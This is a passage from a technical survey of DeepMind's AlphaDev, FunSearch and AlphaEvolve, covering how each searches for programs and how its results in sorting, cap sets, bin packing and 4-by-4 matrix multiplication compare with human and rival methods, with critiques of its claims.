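The number of orderings grows quickly, to 545,835 for eight items. Sorting networks can be tested on fewer lists, because a network that correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list. In the paper's supplement, Mankowitz and colleagues show that this shortcut fails for assembly programs. Their counterexample has 26 instructions and sorts all 16 lists of four 0s and 1s, but not the list 4, 3, 2, 1. The best correct program for four items has 28 instructions, so a search that relied on the shortcut could have returned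 the incorrect program as a record. The researchers proved that the shortcut is safe if the game forbids certain conditional moves. With that restriction and some other changes, a variant of AlphaDev saved three instructions on the six-item sort, two on seven items and one on eight.

Running time is harder to score. During training, the researchers ran each program they timed on 10,000 random inputs and repeated this many times across ten machines. They took the fifth percentile of the results because they assumed that interference from other processes mostly slows a program down. For the final comparisons, they used 100 machines.

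In AlphaDev's neural network, a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, processes the instructions chosen so far. A simpler network processes the contents of registers and memory, which helps AlphaDev predict the effect of the next instruction. AlphaDev combines their outputs to compute a probability for each possible next instruction and separate estimates of the finished program's correctness and speed. An AlphaZero-style tree search like AlphaTensor's then chooses the instruction. Because of the speed estimate, AlphaDev had to time less than 0.002 percent of the programs it generated.

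Training took at most two days, on up to 16 TPU cores with up to 512 further processes playing games. AlphaDev learned to sort three to five items without human-written programs. The researchers did supply the instruction set, the reward and rules excluding illegal or redundant moves, such as two comparisons in a row.

### A copy that turns out to be unnecessary

The supplement lists a 17-instruction program that AlphaDev found for sorting three items. In the table, A, B and C are the items in memory places 1, 2 and 3, and eax, ecx, edx and r8d are registers. Values move from left to right, and cmp records how the value on the right compares with the value on the left.

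| | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | mov place 2, r8d | r8d = B |
| 2 | mov place 3, edx | edx = C |
| 3 | mov place 3, ecx | ecx = C |
| 4 | cmp r8d, ecx | compares C with B |
| 5 | cmovge r8d, edx | edx = the smaller of B and C ("low") |
| 6 | cmovl r8d, ecx | ecx = the larger of B and C ("high") |
| 7 | mov ecx, r8d | r8d = high |
| 8 | mov place 1, eax | eax = A |
| 9 | cmp eax, r8d | compares high with A |
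| 10 | cmovge eax, r8d | r8d = the smaller of A and high |
| 11 | cmovl eax, ecx | ecx = the largest item |
| 12 | mov ecx, place 3 | stores the largest item |
| 13 | cmp edx, eax | compares A with low |
| 14 | cmovle edx, r8d | r8d = the middle item |
| 15 | cmovg edx, eax | eax = the smallest item |
| 16 | mov r8d, place 2 | stores the middle item |
| 17 | mov eax, place 1 | stores the smallest item |

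After instruction 12, two values remain to be put in order: low, in edx, and the smaller of A and high, in r8d. An ordinary compare-and-swap would begin by copying r8d into eax. AlphaDev's program leaves this copy out, so eax still contains A. There are two cases:

- If A is no larger than high, then the smaller of A and high is A itself, and eax already contains the right value.
- If A is larger than high, then eax contains A where the copy would have put high. But instructions 4 to 6 guarantee that high is at least as large as low, so A is larger than low as well. Instruction 15 therefore overwrites eax with low, and the wrong value disappears.

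If the list is 3, 1, 2, then low is 1 and high is 2, and eax contains 3 instead of the expected 2. Both 3 and 2 are larger than 1, so eax becomes 1, r8d keeps 2, and the program stores 1, 2, 3.

The standard network computes the minimum of A, low and high, although the minimum of A and low is always the same number. Mankowitz and colleagues call the saving from leaving out high the swap move. A similar saving, the copy move, removes an instruction from part of the eight-item network. Ullrich and Hack (2024) write in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that ordinary compiler optimisation does not find the swap move, because that requires reasoning about minimums and maximums, not just about which register contains which copy.

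### Instruction counts and running times

When the researchers rewarded short programs, AlphaDev matched or beat the human benchmark every time:

| Routine | Human benchmark | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 items | 18 | 17 |
| 4 items | 28 | 28 |
| 5 items | 46 | 42 |
| Up to 3 items | 33 | 21 |
| Up to 4 items | 66 | 37 |
| Up to 5 items | 115 | 63 |

The larger savings are in the variable sorts, which accept lists of different lengths and so need branches. The human version checks the length and runs a separate sorting network for each case. AlphaDev's program for up to four items shares work between the cases. It sorts the first three items if there are more than two, and if there is a fourth, it inserts it with a shortened routine that relies on the first three already being in order.

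In programs with branches, however, fewer instructions do not reliably mean less time. Among programs for up to five items, longer ones tended to be faster. The researchers therefore trained AlphaDev again on measured running time, and its variable sorts were 4 to 6 percent faster than the human ones, a much smaller margin than one would expect from the instruction counts. On a programming contest problem, AlphaDev's solution had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution, but took 12 percent less time because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

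AlphaDev also produced a branch-free routine for unpacking whole numbers from Google's Protocol Buffers data format. It ran about three times as fast as the existing code. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), also reports a faster routine for hashing, which turns a piece of data into a short code so that a program can look it up quickly. AlphaDev's version was 30 percent faster for inputs of 9 to 16 bytes, and Google released it in its open-source library Abseil.

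### Where the library's speed-up came from

AlphaDev's sorting routines also went into the C++ standard library of LLVM, a widely used open-source compiler project. DeepMind's engineers first translated the assembly programs into C++ by hand. For five items, they chose a program with 43 instructions over the one with 42 because its C++ version was more efficient. The update was the first change to the library's versions of these routines in over a decade. According to the announcement, sorting became up to 70 percent faster for short sequences and about 1.7 percent faster for sequences of more than 250,000 items.

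The supplement breaks these figures down by processor and number type. The 70 percent figure is typical of five-item lists, where running time fell by as much as 79 percent. The 1.7 percent figure is for 32-bit whole numbers on an ARM processor. In the other tests with 262,144 items, the change ranged from 2.8 percent faster to 1.2 percent slower. The effect is small on these long lists because most of the running time is spent splitting them up.

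Mankowitz and colleagues attribute the improvement both to branch-free code and to the swap move, but nearly all of it seems to come from removing branches. The old library code had them, so it was already slower than the sorting networks that served as the human benchmark. The cuts in running time for 32-bit whole numbers do not follow the instructions saved:

| Items | x86 instructions saved against a sorting network | Intel | ARM | AMD |
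|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 55% | 51% | 60% |
| 4 | 0 | 64% | 58% | 70% |
| 5 | 3 | 71% | 61% | 70% |

The four-item routine saves no instructions, yet it gained more speed than the three-item routine on every processor. Sorting three items also took only half as long on ARM processors, where the swap move had no copy to remove. ARM's conditional instructions can write their result to a separate register, so a three-item sort needs no extra copies, as the programmer Justine (2023) points out in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*.

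The most direct comparison is Ullrich and Hack's benchmark for sorting three items. A plain routine with branches took 27.7 milliseconds, a hand-written one without branches took 6.6, and AlphaDev's took 6.7. The deleted instruction already took little time, because modern processors copy between registers mostly by relabelling them.

Even the advantage of branch-free routines can disappear inside a larger program. Justine's quicksort ran 7 percent faster when she replaced its small sorting routines with a simple insertion sort for the short pieces. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) reports a speed-up of about 1.25 times for quicksort on random lists of 10,000 items when it used the networks for three to eight items, but the benefit shrank as the lists grew.

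The routines are still in LLVM's library, which uses the swap move for three and five items and five ordinary compare-and-swap steps for four. It uses these routines only for built-in number types sorted in the usual ascending or descending order, and sorts everything else using code with branches. In 2024 LLVM's developers simplified this part of the library, withdrew the change because of a slowdown, and then restored it, accepting slower sorting of small inputs to fix an earlier slowdown on larger ones.

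### How much of this needed AlphaDev

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that no program with fewer than 17 instructions can sort three items. Within two months, Neri (2023) published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop, so the processor carries out either 10 or 20 instructions depending on the input. The other has 15 instructions and no branches. It does arithmetic on the comparison results to look up each item's final place in a small table.

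The 15-instruction program can only partly replace AlphaDev's because it would misplace items in a list that mixes negative and positive numbers. It reads comparison results from the processor's carry flag, which mimicry's *Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023) explains is valid only for unsigned numbers. Neri's most practical result is a simple C++ routine that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, and ran 6 to 29 percent faster in his tests.

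Neri's programs use instructions or loops that AlphaDev's fixed-length game left out. Ullrich and Hack confirmed by exhaustive search that the claim about 17 instructions is correct for AlphaDev's instruction set. They also proved that the ordinary sorting network for four items is as short as possible, which explains why AlphaDev could only match it. Their best three-item routine using instructions that compute a minimum or maximum directly took 4.6 milliseconds, compared with 5.8 for the best one using conditional moves.

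Their search method needs no neural network and no training. It builds programs one instruction at a time, runs each partial program on every ordering of the items, and continues with those that leave the fewest different arrangements still to sort. It merges partial programs that behave identically and drops any that have lost one of the items or cannot finish within the allowed length. The fastest version also discards candidates that lag behind the best so far, at the risk of missing some solutions. Ullrich and Hack ran it on a notebook computer and compared the times with those reported for AlphaDev:

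| Items | Enumerative search | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

The search starts with the items already in registers, which makes the programs shorter and the problem somewhat easier. Once loading and storing are counted, its programs for three and four items match AlphaDev's 17 and 28 instructions. For five items, Ullrich and Hack give a length of about 33, or 43 with loading and storing, so their program may be one instruction longer than AlphaDev's 42. It still ran 8 percent faster than AlphaDev's. The search is fast because it uses human knowledge of sorting. Ullrich and Hack also tried general-purpose solvers, planning programs and random search, but none of them could produce a program for four items.

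GPT-4, a general model, also found the swap move. In June 2023, days after the paper came out, the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos posted on Twitter that he had given GPT-4 the human version of the instruction sequence and asked for an improvement, and it had proposed deleting the same mov. Nobody had trained GPT-4 for this task or built a game around it. But Papailiopoulos gave it a correct program of about a dozen instructions that he knew contained a superfluous one, and improving such a program is much easier than writing a sorting program from nothing. DeepMind's own random search matched AlphaDev on three items in 0.4 seconds when it started from a nearly optimal program. The demonstration was also a single conversation, so it doesn't show how reliably GPT-4 would find such savings elsewhere.

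The evidence that learning helped AlphaDev is strongest for the variable sorts, which neither Neri, Ullrich and Hack nor Papailiopoulos attempted. DeepMind's random search failed on these when it started from scratch, and even when it started from a good human program, it produced slower routines than AlphaDev's. It examined up to 31 trillion programs, while AlphaDev needed at most 12 million. The comparison was not quite even, because the random search could not time every candidate quickly enough and minimised length instead, which is a poor guide to speed in programs with branches. Predicting running time therefore gave AlphaDev an advantage, though its routines improved on the human ones by only 4 to 6 percent.

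## FunSearch: a language model writes the candidate programs (2023)

FunSearch, which DeepMind presented in December 2023, has an existing language model write short Python functions, on the order of a million per search, and an evaluator scores them. AlphaTensor and AlphaDev each needed a purpose-built game and a neural network trained to play it, but FunSearch does not. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used Codey, a Google model trained on a large body of code, without training it further on their problems.

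FunSearch gets almost all its information about a problem from two pieces of code that a person writes. One is the evaluator, and the other is a skeleton, a program that is complete except for one function, which the model must write. Applying FunSearch to a new problem means rewriting both pieces, and the team did so for four problems.

According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, FunSearch works best when the evaluator is fast, when the score reflects small improvements, and when one function can be separated from the rest of the program. Proving theorems does not fit these conditions, because it is unclear how to score a proof that is only partly right.

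### The cap set problem

The team's main test was the cap set problem, which concerns lists of n entries, each 0, 1 or 2. There are 3ⁿ of these lists, called vectors. Three different vectors form a line if, in every position, their entries are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of vectors that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one for a given n. Each card in the game SET has four features with three options each, so a cap set for n = 4 is a group of cards that contains no valid set.

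For n = 2 there are nine vectors, and the largest cap sets contain four of them. One such set is {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1)}. Its vectors use only 0 and 1, so three of them cannot have three different entries in any position. To form a line they would have to agree in every position, which three different vectors cannot do. Adding any of the other five vectors would complete a line. For example, (2,2) forms one with (0,0) and (1,1).

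By the same argument, the vectors without a 2 form a cap set in any dimension. This set has 2ⁿ vectors, or 256 for n = 8, but larger cap sets exist. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to n = 6, where it is 112. For n = 8, the largest cap set known before FunSearch had 496 vectors. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of combinations at roughly 10⁷⁶⁰, which is too many to try them all.

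### One cycle of the search

The skeleton for this problem builds a cap set greedily. It calls a priority function, the only part the model writes, to give every vector a number. It then goes through the vectors from the highest number to the lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. The result is always a valid cap set, and the evaluator counts its members.

The search starts from a function that returns 0 for every vector. The skeleton breaks ties by taking vectors in numerical order, so it ends up with the 256 vectors that contain no 2. Then the following cycle repeats:

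1. The search loop picks one of ten islands at random. An island is a separate population of programs, and each one begins with a copy of the starting function.
2. The loop picks two programs from that island. It favours high scores and, among programs with the same scores, short ones.
3. It puts the two functions into a prompt, the worse one first, and names them priority_v0 and priority_v1. Below them it adds the heading of a function called priority_v2, with nothing under it. The model fills in the rest.
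4. The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function. It discards programs that crash, produce invalid output or exceed the limits, which for cap sets are 30 seconds and 2 gigabytes of memory.
5. The loop stores the remaining programs and their scores on the same island.

Every four hours, the loop clears the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. An island can get stuck with programs that no small change improves, and resetting it frees computing time for more promising programs. In a typical experiment, 15 copies of the model wrote programs and 150 evaluators tested them.

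Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, objects that nobody tells the model which problem it is working on. This is slightly overstated, because a comment in the starting function mentions adding a vector "to the cap set". But the prompt leaves out the skeleton, the evaluator and the actual scores, so the model has little information about the problem besides the two examples.

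### Why search for a program

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, 16 more than the previous record. It did so in only 4 of 140 runs.

A direct search for the set would have to choose hundreds of vectors one by one. A priority function ranks all 6,561 vectors with a few lines of code, and changing one line can change the ranks of hundreds of them. This helps only if good solutions are regular enough for a short rule to describe them, as large cap sets seem to be. DeepMind had first tried using reinforcement learning to search for the sets directly, but Alhussein Fawzi, who worked on both AlphaTensor and FunSearch, told Davis that this approach did not scale to large problems.

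People can also read a program. The winning function compared entries in mirrored positions, pairing the second with the eighth, the third with the seventh and the fourth with the sixth. The researchers also noticed that the first 128 vectors it selected contained no zeros. From this they worked out that the 128 were exactly the zero-free vectors in which at least two of the three pairs match. They found similar rules for the other 384 vectors and could then write down the whole set without the search.

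Reading the code helped even more with the related question of how fast the largest cap sets grow as n increases. Their size grows roughly like Cⁿ, where the number C is called the capacity. Mathematicians have proved that C is at most 2.756. Lower bounds on C come from admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set of 792 vectors in 12 dimensions, which raised the lower bound on C from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

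The researchers then saw that the program treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the entries within a group left the set unchanged. Fewer than 1 percent of admissible sets of this kind have that symmetry. The researchers rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets, which made it feasible to find much larger ones. A set of 237,984 vectors in 24 dimensions, generated by a function of about 15 lines, raised the bound to 2.2202. *X-evolve* (2025) reports a bound of 2.2203 from another search based on language models. These gains are small compared with the remaining gap to 2.756.

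The researchers also compared FunSearch with a SAT solver, a standard program for problems made up of many yes-or-no choices. They ran 1,024 copies of the solver in parallel for at least 50 hours each. Without extra hints, the solver found only the smallest of five admissible sets, in 9 dimensions, while FunSearch found four of the five. With constraints a mathematician had designed by hand, the solver reached 11 dimensions. FunSearch reached 15 with the symmetry, which also came from human observation.

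Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch does well because it favours solutions with a short description. Davis replies that the shortest program for the largest cap set would try every possible set, which would take impossibly long. FunSearch's time limit rules out such programs, so the search favours rules that are short and quick to run.

Readable programs have helped in later work too. In *The Art of Being Difficult* (2026), researchers used FunSearch to look for inputs on which best fit, a standard rule for packing items into bins, performs badly. They generalised one of its programs by hand into a simple family of inputs, with m items of size m + 1, m + 1 items of size m, and bins that hold m(m + 1). Two bins are enough if each holds only one size. But when m is large and the items arrive in random order, best fit almost always mixes the sizes and then needs at least three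 bins. This proves that best fit can use 1.5 times as many bins as necessary in random order, which improves on the best earlier lower bound of 1.3.

### Packing bins

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to improve on best fit, a rule for online bin packing. In this problem, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next one appears, using as few bins as possible overall. First fit puts the item into the first bin with enough room, and best fit puts it into the fullest bin that can still take it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores the bins for each item.

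The team trained one function on items with sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100, and another on sizes from a Weibull distribution, a roughly bell-shaped curve that resembles many real scheduling problems. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum:

| Item sizes | Number of items | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 120 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
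| Even spread | 250 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| Even spread | 500 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| Even spread | 1,000 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull | 5,000 | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
| Weibull | 10,000 | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull | 100,000 | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The function for evenly spread sizes avoids leaving gaps too small for any item. If an item of size 50 arrives and a bin has 68 units left, best fit may put it there and leave a gap of 18, although no item is smaller than 20. FunSearch's function accepts a bin if at most 7 units would remain. Otherwise it looks for a bin that would have more than 21 units left.

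These results depend heavily on the kind of items being packed. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested ten packing rules on 6,064 problems from 12 collections. Best fit came first overall, and FunSearch's function for evenly spread sizes came second. FunSearch's Weibull function came last, with almost 20 times as many excess bins as best fit.

Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, also question how much people can learn from the programs. The Weibull function is only a few lines long, but one line subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. They had to run experiments to work out what the function does, as they would with a black box. They then wrote a rule with two adjustable thresholds, one for what counts as a tight fit and one for how much space must remain in the bin otherwise. It slightly outperformed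 FunSearch's functions on both kinds of items, and tuning it took minutes on a laptop. They admit that knowing a better rule existed may have helped them find it. They also found no earlier research on these distributions, so beating best fit on them was probably easier than the table suggests.

### The cost of a search

The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* gives the cost of repeating one experiment, the search for a complete symmetric admissible set in 15 dimensions, which generated about two million programs. With StarCoder, an open model with 15 billion parameters, the search would take two days on 15 graphics processors and five ordinary servers and cost an estimated $800 to $1,400. It would use about 0.5 percent as much electricity as training StarCoder did.

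That was for a single attempt, and most attempts failed. Codey found the complete set in two of five runs, and StarCoder did not find it in any. Later searches on other problems have used far fewer model calls. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), for example, reports 2,100 calls for an algorithm that finds patterns in DNA.

### Does the model matter?

Romera-Paredes and colleagues write that their results are "not too sensitive to the exact choice of LLM", provided it has learned from enough code. They deliberately chose a fast model over a slower one that writes better programs. To see what each part contributed, they changed one thing at a time and ran each version five times on the 15-dimensional problem, where a complete set has 3,003 vectors:

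| Version | Runs that found the complete set |
|---|---|
| FunSearch with Codey | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in the prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution: the same starting prompt every time | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder instead of Codey | 0 of 5 |
| Random changes instead of a language model | 0 of 5 |

Removing the skeleton or the evolution worsened the results most. Changing the model mattered much less, since StarCoder's best sets still improved on the earlier bound for the capacity. Each version was run only five times, so the difference between two successes and none could easily be chance.

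Random changes to the code did clearly worse than the language model. After more than 50 million programs, every random run was still at least 240 vectors short, even though the researchers had designed the changes with FunSearch's best programs in mind, which should have made the task easier. The language model's advantage was greatest early on. According to figures that DeepMind gave Davis, the model's best run began 1,161 vectors short and was 468 short after 840 calls, but took 1.7 million calls to finish. The random version needed more than a million programs to come within 800 vectors.

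So FunSearch benefits greatly from having a language model, but it is less clear that a better one helps. Ellenberg and colleagues tested this more widely in 2025 with their own version of FunSearch. Jordan Ellenberg, a mathematician, had also worked on the original. They gave seven models the same budget of text and ran each eight times on the eight-dimensional cap set problem:

| Model | Average result | Best result | Cost per run |
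|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral Mamba | 390 | 448 | $0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 388 | 397 | $20 |
| Mistral Tiny | 387 | 448 | $0.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 382 | 396 | $8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 375 | 392 | $0.88 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 368 | 394 | $3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 348 | 379 | $0.50 |

Price was only weakly related to performance. GPT-4o, the most expensive model, did best on average on a second problem but was among the worst on a third. Longer searches did not help either. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of eight short runs, costing $4 in total, beat a single long run costing $25 on all three problems. However, no model came near 512 or even the older record of 496, so the test shows only how the models compare in short searches. In *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), a later project that used FunSearch on a problem about permutations, occasional runs with larger models brought no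 visible improvement.

This is the first evidence from these systems that a modest, frozen general model may be enough if people supply a good skeleton, search loop and evaluator. But FunSearch gives a stronger model little chance to do better. Davis points out that even an AI with superhuman mathematical ability could not use that ability here, because the model is never asked for a large cap set, only for another function like the two in the prompt. Romera-Paredes and colleagues expected better models to make FunSearch more effective. Testing properly whether a stronger model helps would require a system in which the model is told the problem and can change more than one short function.

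## AlphaEvolve: evolving whole programs with Gemini (2025)

DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, gives its language model far more to work with. Its prompts can describe the problem and show how earlier programs scored, and the model may change any part of a program hundreds of lines long. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) introduced it in a white paper, *AlphaEvolve*, and compare it with FunSearch on eight points:

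| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can change | one function | a whole code file |
| Length of the evolved code | 10 to 20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | any |
| Time to score a candidate | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on AI chips |
| Model outputs needed | millions | thousands |
| Choice of model | small, no benefit from a larger one | benefits from the strongest models |
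| Information in the prompt | earlier programs only | background, instructions and feedback |
| Scores | one | several at once |

AlphaEvolve still depends on an evaluator, so Novikov and colleagues exclude tasks that need experiments by hand.

### One round of the search

The white paper illustrates the procedure with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. A round goes as follows:

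1. The user supplies a working program and marks, with special comments, the blocks that AlphaEvolve may change. The rest stays fixed. The starting version can be crude, for instance a function that always returns the same number. In the example, the marked blocks define the network and its training settings.
2. The user also writes a function called evaluate, which runs the program and returns one or more scores. Here it returns measures such as the accuracy of the trained network.
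3. The search loop picks one program to improve and a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. In the example, the model sees an earlier network with 79.6 percent accuracy and the current one with 86.2 percent. The user can add equations, instructions or whole research papers. The model can also write advice for its own prompts, which the loop evolves in a separate database.
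4. A Gemini model answers with a list of edits. Each edit quotes the exact piece of code to find and gives the code that should replace it. In the example, the model comments that the network is too simple, doubles its three main blocks to six and switches to a different training rule. For short programs, the user can ask for a complete rewrite instead.
5. The loop applies the edits and sends the new program to the evaluators. The tests can become harder in stages, so that a faulty program fails on a small case before it uses up much computing time. If a quality such as simplicity is hard to measure in code, the user can have a language model grade it.
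6. The loop stores the new program and its scores in the database, where later prompts can draw on it.

In 2025, the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of AlphaEvolve's proposals, and the slower but stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed better ones. Because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of proposals, it can use about 100 hours of computing to test each one.

The database has to keep good programs without letting them all become alike. It combines islands, which FunSearch also used, with MAP-Elites, a method that sorts candidates by some characteristic and keeps the best of each kind. An unusual program can therefore survive without having the highest score. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such characteristics. Using several scores also adds variety. Novikov and colleagues found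 that this often improved results even when they cared about only one score, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently.

The user must also decide whether the evolved program should construct a solution directly, as in FunSearch, or search for one. Novikov and colleagues suspect that direct construction suits symmetrical solutions, which a short rule can describe, and that search suits irregular ones.

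### A program that looks for algorithms

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. AlphaEvolve evolved a search program, and that program, rather than a Gemini model, found the method.

The search program uses numerical optimisation. It fixes the number of products in advance, say at 48, and treats every entry of their lists u, v and w as an adjustable number. Each product has 48 entries, so there are 2,304 complex numbers in total. The program starts from random values, adds up the 48 simple blocks and measures how far the sum is from the matrix multiplication tensor. This error is called the loss. The program then calculates how a small change in each number would affect the loss, moves them all in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. If the loss reaches zero, the numbers describe a correct algorithm.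 Often, though, such a search gets stuck first, or approaches a solution that is not exact once its values are rounded.

The team started AlphaEvolve with a plain version of this program. The evaluator ran each evolved version on a set of matrix sizes from several random starting points, and rounded the results to whole or half numbers to make sure the algorithms were exact. For each size, it scored the program on the fewest multiplications any run reached and on the share of runs that reached that number. The second score matters because it can improve long before the first does.

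The successful version took 15 rounds of changes. Compared with the original, it does the following:

- It penalises values that are far from whole or half numbers. This penalty starts at zero and grows, so the search can roam freely at first and later settle on values that survive rounding.
- It adds random noise to the numbers, to their adjustments and to the target tensor, and sometimes replaces a number with a random one. This can free a search that is stuck.
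- It keeps the numbers small, with smaller starting values, a penalty on large ones and a soft limit that tightens and loosens every 2,000 steps.
- It varies 13 settings between runs, where the original varied two.

Novikov and colleagues call these changes highly non-trivial. Most of the tricks are familiar from machine learning, though, and the hard part was probably finding a combination that works on this problem. The researchers also made important choices. They started with a program that already used complex numbers, which AlphaTensor's game did not allow, and they asked in the prompt for solutions close to whole numbers. For some other matrix sizes, they added more of their own ideas to the starting program.

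AlphaEvolve improved on the best known multiplication count for 14 of the 54 matrix sizes it was tested on, by one to three multiplications each. For a 3-by-4 matrix times a 4-by-7 one, for example, the count fell from 66 to 63. One of the 14 improvements follows directly from the 4-by-4 result. Multiplying a 4-by-4 matrix by a 4-by-8 one amounts to two 4-by-4 products, so reducing each from 49 multiplications to 48 reduces the total from 98 to 96. For 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the existing records of 23 and 93.

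### Methods with 48 or fewer multiplications before 2025

Winograd's method of 1968 also uses 48 multiplications for 4-by-4 matrices, but it cannot be applied to blocks because it relies on x₂y₂ being equal to y₂x₂, which is generally false when the entries are themselves matrices. To compute x₁y₁ + x₂y₂, the method multiplies (x₁ + y₂) by (x₂ + y₁) and then subtracts x₁x₂ and y₁y₂. This takes three multiplications instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so all the entries in that row or column can share them. Each of the 16 entries of the product then needs two multiplications of its own, for a total of 32. The four rows and four columns need two each, which brings the total to 48.

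However, multiplying out the brackets gives y₂x₂, while the answer needs x₂y₂, and the order matters for blocks. The same restriction applies to Waksman's 1970 method, which uses 46 multiplications. That method also needs division by 2, a requirement that Rosowski later removed, according to *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*. Rosowski's *Fast Commutative Matrix Algorithm* (2019) also gives a method for multiplying 3-by-3 matrices with 21 multiplications, two fewer than Laderman's.

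AlphaEvolve's method therefore improves on Strassen's among methods that work recursively, but it did not set a record for a single multiplication of 4-by-4 matrices of ordinary numbers. Novikov and colleagues make this distinction in a footnote. The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), omits it and compares the result only with Strassen's algorithm and AlphaTensor's.

AlphaEvolve's method was probably not the first with 48 multiplications, even among recursive methods. Kaporin (2024), in *Semi-analytical solution of brent equations*, reported one ten months earlier, along with a method for multiplying 2-by-4 by 4-by-5 matrices that uses 32 multiplications. The white paper lists both counts as improvements by AlphaEvolve. Igor Kaporin, who works at a research centre of the Russian Academy of Sciences, reduced the number of unknowns several-fold and then solved the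 remaining equations with a conventional numerical method.

Researchers disagree about who deserves credit for the 48-multiplication algorithm over the complex numbers. Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, attribute one to Kaporin, while the University of Lille's online catalogue and the research group Epoch AI credit AlphaEvolve, possibly because Kaporin's result was numerical. A 2024 check of his method, cited in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations*, describes it as exact "up to the floating point tolerance", meaning up to the computer's rounding error. In any case, a person with a good reformulation and ordinary optimisation software could reach 48 without a language model.

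The two algorithms are different, which follows from work on versions that avoid complex numbers. That work relies on changes of coordinates like those AlphaTensor used. For invertible matrices U, V and W, (UAV⁻¹)(VBW⁻¹) = U(AB)W⁻¹, so absorbing U, V and W into an algorithm's coefficients gives a new algorithm with the same number of multiplications. A few weeks after the announcement, Dumas and colleagues found a transformation that turns all of AlphaEvolve's complex coefficients into fractions. The algorithm's 48 products form two families, of 16 and 32, and the same group of symmetries generates each family from a single product. So they only had to find a transformation that made those two products and four basic symmetries free of complex numbers.

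Moran and colleagues later developed a general procedure for deciding whether such a transformation exists. One exists for AlphaEvolve's algorithm but not for Kaporin's, so no change of coordinates turns one algorithm into the other. They also proved that no transformation can make AlphaEvolve's coefficients whole numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) gives another version with fractions that loses less precision to rounding.

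These methods have little practical value so far. When Dumas and colleagues count additions as well as multiplications, the first version of their algorithm needs about 10.8 × n^2.7925 operations for n-by-n matrices, compared with about 7 × n^2.807 for Strassen's formulas. The new method therefore needs fewer operations only when the matrices are at least about six trillion entries wide. A second version reduces the factor from 10.8 to 7 by working in different coordinates throughout, a technique that can also speed up Strassen's method.

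Nobody knows whether 48 multiplications is the minimum. In *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, Epoch AI lists finding a method that uses fewer as an open problem and considers it unlikely that 48 is the best possible.

### What happens without evolution, context or a strong model

Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's parts one at a time to test how much each contributed. They ran these tests on the matrix search and on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping.

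On both tasks, results were worse without evolution (the model received the same starting program every time) and without context (the prompt contained no information about the specific problem). On the matrix task, they were also worse when only a small model wrote the edits, when the model could change only the loss function, and when it could not improve its own prompts. The white paper shows the results as curves averaged over three runs, but it gives no figures for the gaps and says only that every part made a significant difference.

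The test with the small model is the white paper's main evidence that AlphaEvolve works better with a stronger language model. This evidence is limited because the test covers only one task and compares a small model with a mixture of small and large ones. The mixture might have done better because its proposals were more varied, and the team did not report a test with the large model alone.

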